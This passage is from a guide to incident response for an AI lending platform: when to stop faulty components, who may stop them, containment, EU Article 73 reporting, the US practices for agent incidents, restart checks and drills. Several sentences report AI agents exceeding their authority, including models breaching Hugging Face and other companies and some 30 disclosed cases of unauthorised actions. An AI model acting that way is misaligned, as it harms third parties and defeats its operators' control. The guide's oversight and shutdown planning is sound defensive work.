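| Whole agent | 3,000 euros for 15 employees | Up to 12,000 euros | 25% |
| Whole platform, because of the reader | 800,000 euros | 60,000 euros | Over 100% |

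By this calculation, it never pays to stop the platform because of a fault in the reader, even if the fault is certain, because the fault would have to cost more than 800,000 euros a day.

The result depends heavily on the fallback. If the previous reader also misread 1% more applications than the new one normally does, it would add 200 errors a day, costing 30,000 euros. Staff would then need to be 77% sure before switching. A lender that keeps its fallbacks in good condition can stop on weaker evidence.

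Staff can estimate p from past alarms. With the lowest alarm limit described earlier, the lender gets about two false alarms a year and one real fault every two years, so only 20% of alarms are real. That is too low to justify switching, so the reader should keep running while a clerk checks more files. Suppose the first 100 files contain three misreadings instead of the usual one. That result is about 3.7 times as likely with the fault as without it, which raises the probability of a fault to 48%. Staff should then switch, after less than two hours, and finish checking afterwards.

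Staff must use the probability that the fault is in the component they intend to stop. If they are 90% sure that something is wrong and suspect the reader and the scoring model equally, the probability for the reader is 45%, which is enough to stop it. If they suspect all six components equally, the probability for each is 15%, and they should trace the fault further before stopping any of them.

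Saul recommends that organisations also work out, before an incident, how much harm doing nothing would cause, which is one part of the lender's calculation.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts only the lender's money, but the fault also makes the lender refuse 120 good applicants a day. If each of them pays 200 euros more in interest elsewhere, the daily harm rises to 84,000 euros and the probability needed to justify a stop falls to 19%. But if the 160 applicants who leave each day during a stop also lose 200 euros each, stopping costs 48,000 euros a day and the probability needed rises to 57%. Counting harm to applicants therefore doesn't always favour a stop. The lender can keep more of these 160 people by telling them how long a clerk will need.

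The calculation also treats reversible and irreversible losses alike. When a mistake can't be reversed, such as a payment to a thief, staff should stop the system on weaker evidence than the calculation requires.

Some responses to an alarm are also permanent. SC Media's *AI in network detection and response* argues that a model's score alone should never trigger an irreversible action. In its opening scenario, software cuts off part of a company's network, and six hours later nobody can establish why because the system has already deleted the traffic records. For the lender, a 27% suspicion is enough to switch readers, since staff can switch back within minutes, but it would not be enough to cancel signed loans.

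Legal duties can override the calculation. If the scoring model unlawfully discriminates against women, the lender can't justify running it by showing that stopping it would be expensive.

### Who may stop what

Somebody has to be allowed to act on the result, including at night. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives an example of how to divide the work. An incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an engineer does it. They consult the legal department and inform the communications staff.

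Consultation takes time, and each hour of the reader's fault costs 2,500 euros. The lender should therefore get legal advice on the likely stops when it writes its plan. It could then allocate authority according to what a mistaken stop would cost:

| Stop | Who can order it alone | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| One refund or conversation | The agent's harness, automatically | Hold it |
| All of the agent's refunds | Any customer-service employee | Stop at once |
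| New document reader or scoring model | The engineer on duty | Stop after 30 minutes |
| Whole platform | A director or named deputy | Keep running |

Running the previous reader for an hour costs about 670 euros if the alarm was false. The lender should tell its engineers that it accepts this cost, because people who expect blame for a false alarm will wait until they are certain.

### Why the default matters

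The last column shows the default action when staff don't know what is wrong, as is usual early in an incident. Knight Capital's default was to keep trading while its technicians looked for the cause.

OpenAI has adopted the opposite default for research on its more capable models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that the company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Axios described the rule in the same way in September. OpenAI also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the system detecting something, so up to an hour can pass before a pause.

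People still have to carry out the rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures call for an immediate pause after the 30 minutes, while OpenAI itself writes only that it expects one. According to Axios, OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but if it is true, the 30-minute rule would have left plenty of time to stop them.

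The time limit has to match how fast the harm grows. In 30 minutes, the reader's fault costs the lender 1,250 euros. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so a 30-minute limit would still have let it lose around $300 million. The lender's agent could use up its daily refund limit in one minute, so its refunds should stop at once.

A default also needs a rule for when monitoring fails. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, new US guidance calls for shutdown policies that cover monitoring failures as well as unintended activity. For example, if the lender's hourly comparison of refunds with recorded fees stops working, the harness should hold refunds until the comparison is running again.

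### The first day

Suppose the alarm sounds at 09:00, four days after the document reader began misreading payslips. By then, it has misread about 1,600 applications on top of its usual errors.

The first step is to contain the fault. The engineer on duty can't confirm that the alarm is false, and so sends all applications to the previous reader at 09:30. Staff also hold that morning's payments on loans approved the day before. About 24 of these loans are for people who can't afford them. If the fault were in the agent, staff would withdraw its credentials. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many tools and services.

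Staff then preserve the evidence, ideally within the next hour. They redirect applications away from the faulty reader without overwriting or deleting it. They copy its settings and prompt, note which version of the supplier's model it used, and suspend the automatic deletion of logs and payslip images. They also ask the supplier to preserve its evidence, because some of it may exist only on the supplier's servers.

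Next, staff look for the people affected by rerunning the stored documents through the previous reader and comparing the incomes that the two versions extract. At the 450 requests a minute that the lender reserves for the reader, this takes about three hours. Checking all 80,000 applications by hand would take 40 clerks almost five days at one minute each. The two versions will disagree on the 1,600 faulty readings and on up to 1,600 others, because each version makes about 200 ordinary errors a day. The clerks can compare these cases, up to 3,200 in all, with the payslips in 80 minutes. The method misses any payslip that both versions misread in the same way.

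By mid-afternoon, staff have a list:

| Result of the misreading | People in four days | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 480 | Offer the loan without a new application |
| Wrongly approved | 96 | Stop unpaid loans where the contract allows, and offer the others a lower amount or a longer term |
| Decision unchanged | 1,024 | Correct the stored income |

The lender should notify its supplier in the morning, before the list is complete, because the same model may be failing the supplier's other customers. It can tell the applicants that afternoon. A useful letter gives the income the lender used and the correct one, and explains what happens next. The lender should also write to people whose decision did not change if it passed their wrong income to anyone else, such as a credit agency.

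Staff should record corrections as new entries in the audit trail, so that an auditor can still see the original decisions. They must also remove the wrong incomes from future training data, because the lender retrains its scoring model every month and the errors could otherwise affect decisions long after the reader is repaired.

### Reporting a serious incident under the EU AI Act

Some incidents also require a report to the authorities. Under the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

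| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This is another reason for the lender to keep the faulty reader intact. The authority has seven days after the notification to take appropriate measures.

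SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths, serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An ordinary misreading of payslips would probably not qualify. But if the system mostly misread foreign workers' payslips, the wrong refusals might amount to discrimination, and the lender might have to report them.

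The lender can't avoid the duty just by saying that a document reader isn't a credit-scoring model. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person.

When a company deploys someone else's system, the provider normally reports serious incidents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the provider's obligations pass to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the provider, for example because it gets no answer within 24 hours. Under Article 73, companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU law need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives critical infrastructure as an example. A lender that already reports incidents to its financial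 supervisor may also qualify for this narrower duty.

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems and has no start date of its own. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* confirms that the provision making credit scoring high-risk has moved to 2 December 2027, so the lender's reporting duty presumably begins then, subject to the exemption for systems already in service.

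The draft reporting guidance may also fit some incidents badly. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that it assumes each incident involves one system and has one cause. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit agreement. Treating linked systems as one would help with a mismatch between the lender's own scoring and pricing models, but not with an incident caused by several companies' systems.

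### The ten US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The ten voluntary practices are meant to help developers prevent, prepare for and respond to incidents in which AI systems do not act as intended or authorised. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

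The practices fall into five stages. The examples in this table draw on a summary in the National Law Review:

| Stage | Subject of the practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls, readiness of staff | Give an agent only the access its task requires |
| Detect | Monitoring, security of the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | Evidence, shutdown | Preserve models, logs and refused actions, and pause similar agents |
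| Recover | Containment before a restart | Check that the shutdown mechanism works |
| Report | Affected parties, government, the public | Notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised |

The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions, such as unauthorised payments, that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security measures. Actions that an attacker caused with a hidden instruction don't count. A wrong refund by the lender's agent could therefore be a control incident if nobody instructed it, but not if an attacker did. Staff won't know at the start which has happened, so they need the same first steps for both. The document reader's fault falls outside the definition because the reader takes no actions.

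According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a two-part update of its general incident-response guide. A possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. That part would suit the lender better, because the lender's reader can be technically secure and still cause harm with wrong outputs.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the practices for overlooking affected third parties. Its author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writes that four AI developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

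The most practical part of this criticism concerns late notification. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the breach, which would have left an organisation with that limit six days to save its records from the day it happened. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then such records would have been gone.

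The criticism goes a little too far, because under the practices developers should notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them. The practices are much less useful to the recipient of such a notice, who has to cancel access and search for damage in its own systems. Mitiga sells security services to companies in this position, but the point does not depend on its figures. The lender could prepare by giving its suppliers an emergency contact and keeping its access logs for longer than 90 days.

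### Conditions for restarting

Under the October practices, an organisation should restart an agent only from versions it has verified, after repairing or reporting any weakness the agent exploited. It should check that monitoring, logging, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Senior managers must be satisfied with the remaining risk, and the organisation should record that decision.

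OpenAI used a replay in 2026, after pausing internal access to a model designed for very long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company tested its new safeguards on a small set of earlier cases in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. The company gives no figures, and it notes that the model does not necessarily repeat the same action in a replay. The test is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards would miss something new.

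After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restarted its research one workload at a time. It first paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever the models could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed more changes. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work to the new environments. It also paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Restarting workloads one at a time takes longer, but each can resume as soon as it is ready.

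By its own sum, the lender could restart the repaired reader as soon as the probability that the fault remains falls below 27%. It can afford to be stricter because the previous reader is already doing the work. Four checks would be reasonable:

1. The repaired reader misreads no more than about 1% of the stored applications from the four days of the fault.
2. It does equally well on new payslips that the engineers did not use for the repair.
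3. The alarm sounds when staff feed the old, faulty readings into a copy of the monitoring system.
4. The switch to the previous reader still works.

The reader can then resume with 5% of applications, or 1,000 a day, as in any gradual release. If clerks check all of them, one day is usually enough to tell whether the repair worked.

Restarting should require more people than stopping. An engineer working alone at three in the morning can stop the reader, but the head of credit risk should approve restarting it. That approval should be based on evidence from someone who did not write the repair.

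### A drill for a partial stop

The simplest drill is a discussion. In-Q-Tel's *AI incident response guidebook* (2026) describes a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An exercise like this can reveal that two managers each think the other has to approve a stop, but it doesn't test whether the switch works.

The lender needs a live drill for that. It can run it during the hour each month when it already plans to send every application to the previous reader. The organiser picks the time without telling the staff on duty and makes sure the lead engineer is sometimes away.

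That morning, the organiser adds 20 invented applications with wrong incomes, marked so that they can't lead to a loan. Three of them are among the 100 files that a clerk checks. The clerk should report them, and the engineer on duty should stop the new reader. The targets below are suggestions:

| What to time or check | Target | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| From the clerk's report to an engineer's reply | 5 minutes | Nobody replies, or the only person with the password is away |
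| From the reply to a decision | 30 minutes | Staff are still unsure and the new reader is still running |
| From the decision to the last application the new reader handles | 5 minutes | Any later application reaches it |
| The other components | No interruption | One crashes, or applications pile up |
| Preserving the evidence | 60 minutes | The stopped version or its settings are missing |
| Finding the invented applications | Same day | Staff miss any of the 20 |
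| Return to the new reader | 15 minutes | The platform loses an application or decides it twice |

Stopping the whole platform also counts as a failure, even if it is quick. So does an undocumented workaround, such as an engineer using a colleague's password, because it may not be available next time.

The organiser should stop the drill if it starts to harm real applicants, for example if the previous reader refuses far more people than usual. A drill stopped for this reason has also failed, but it is valuable because the lender has learned during a planned hour that its fallback doesn't work. Staff should fix whatever failed and repeat that part within days, without waiting for next month's drill.

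Timing each stage of a drill separately shows where practice or money would help. Suppose a drill takes 45 minutes from the clerk's report to the last application, and staff spend 38 of them trying to reach a manager. A faster switch would save very little time, but letting the engineer on duty decide alone would remove most of the delay.
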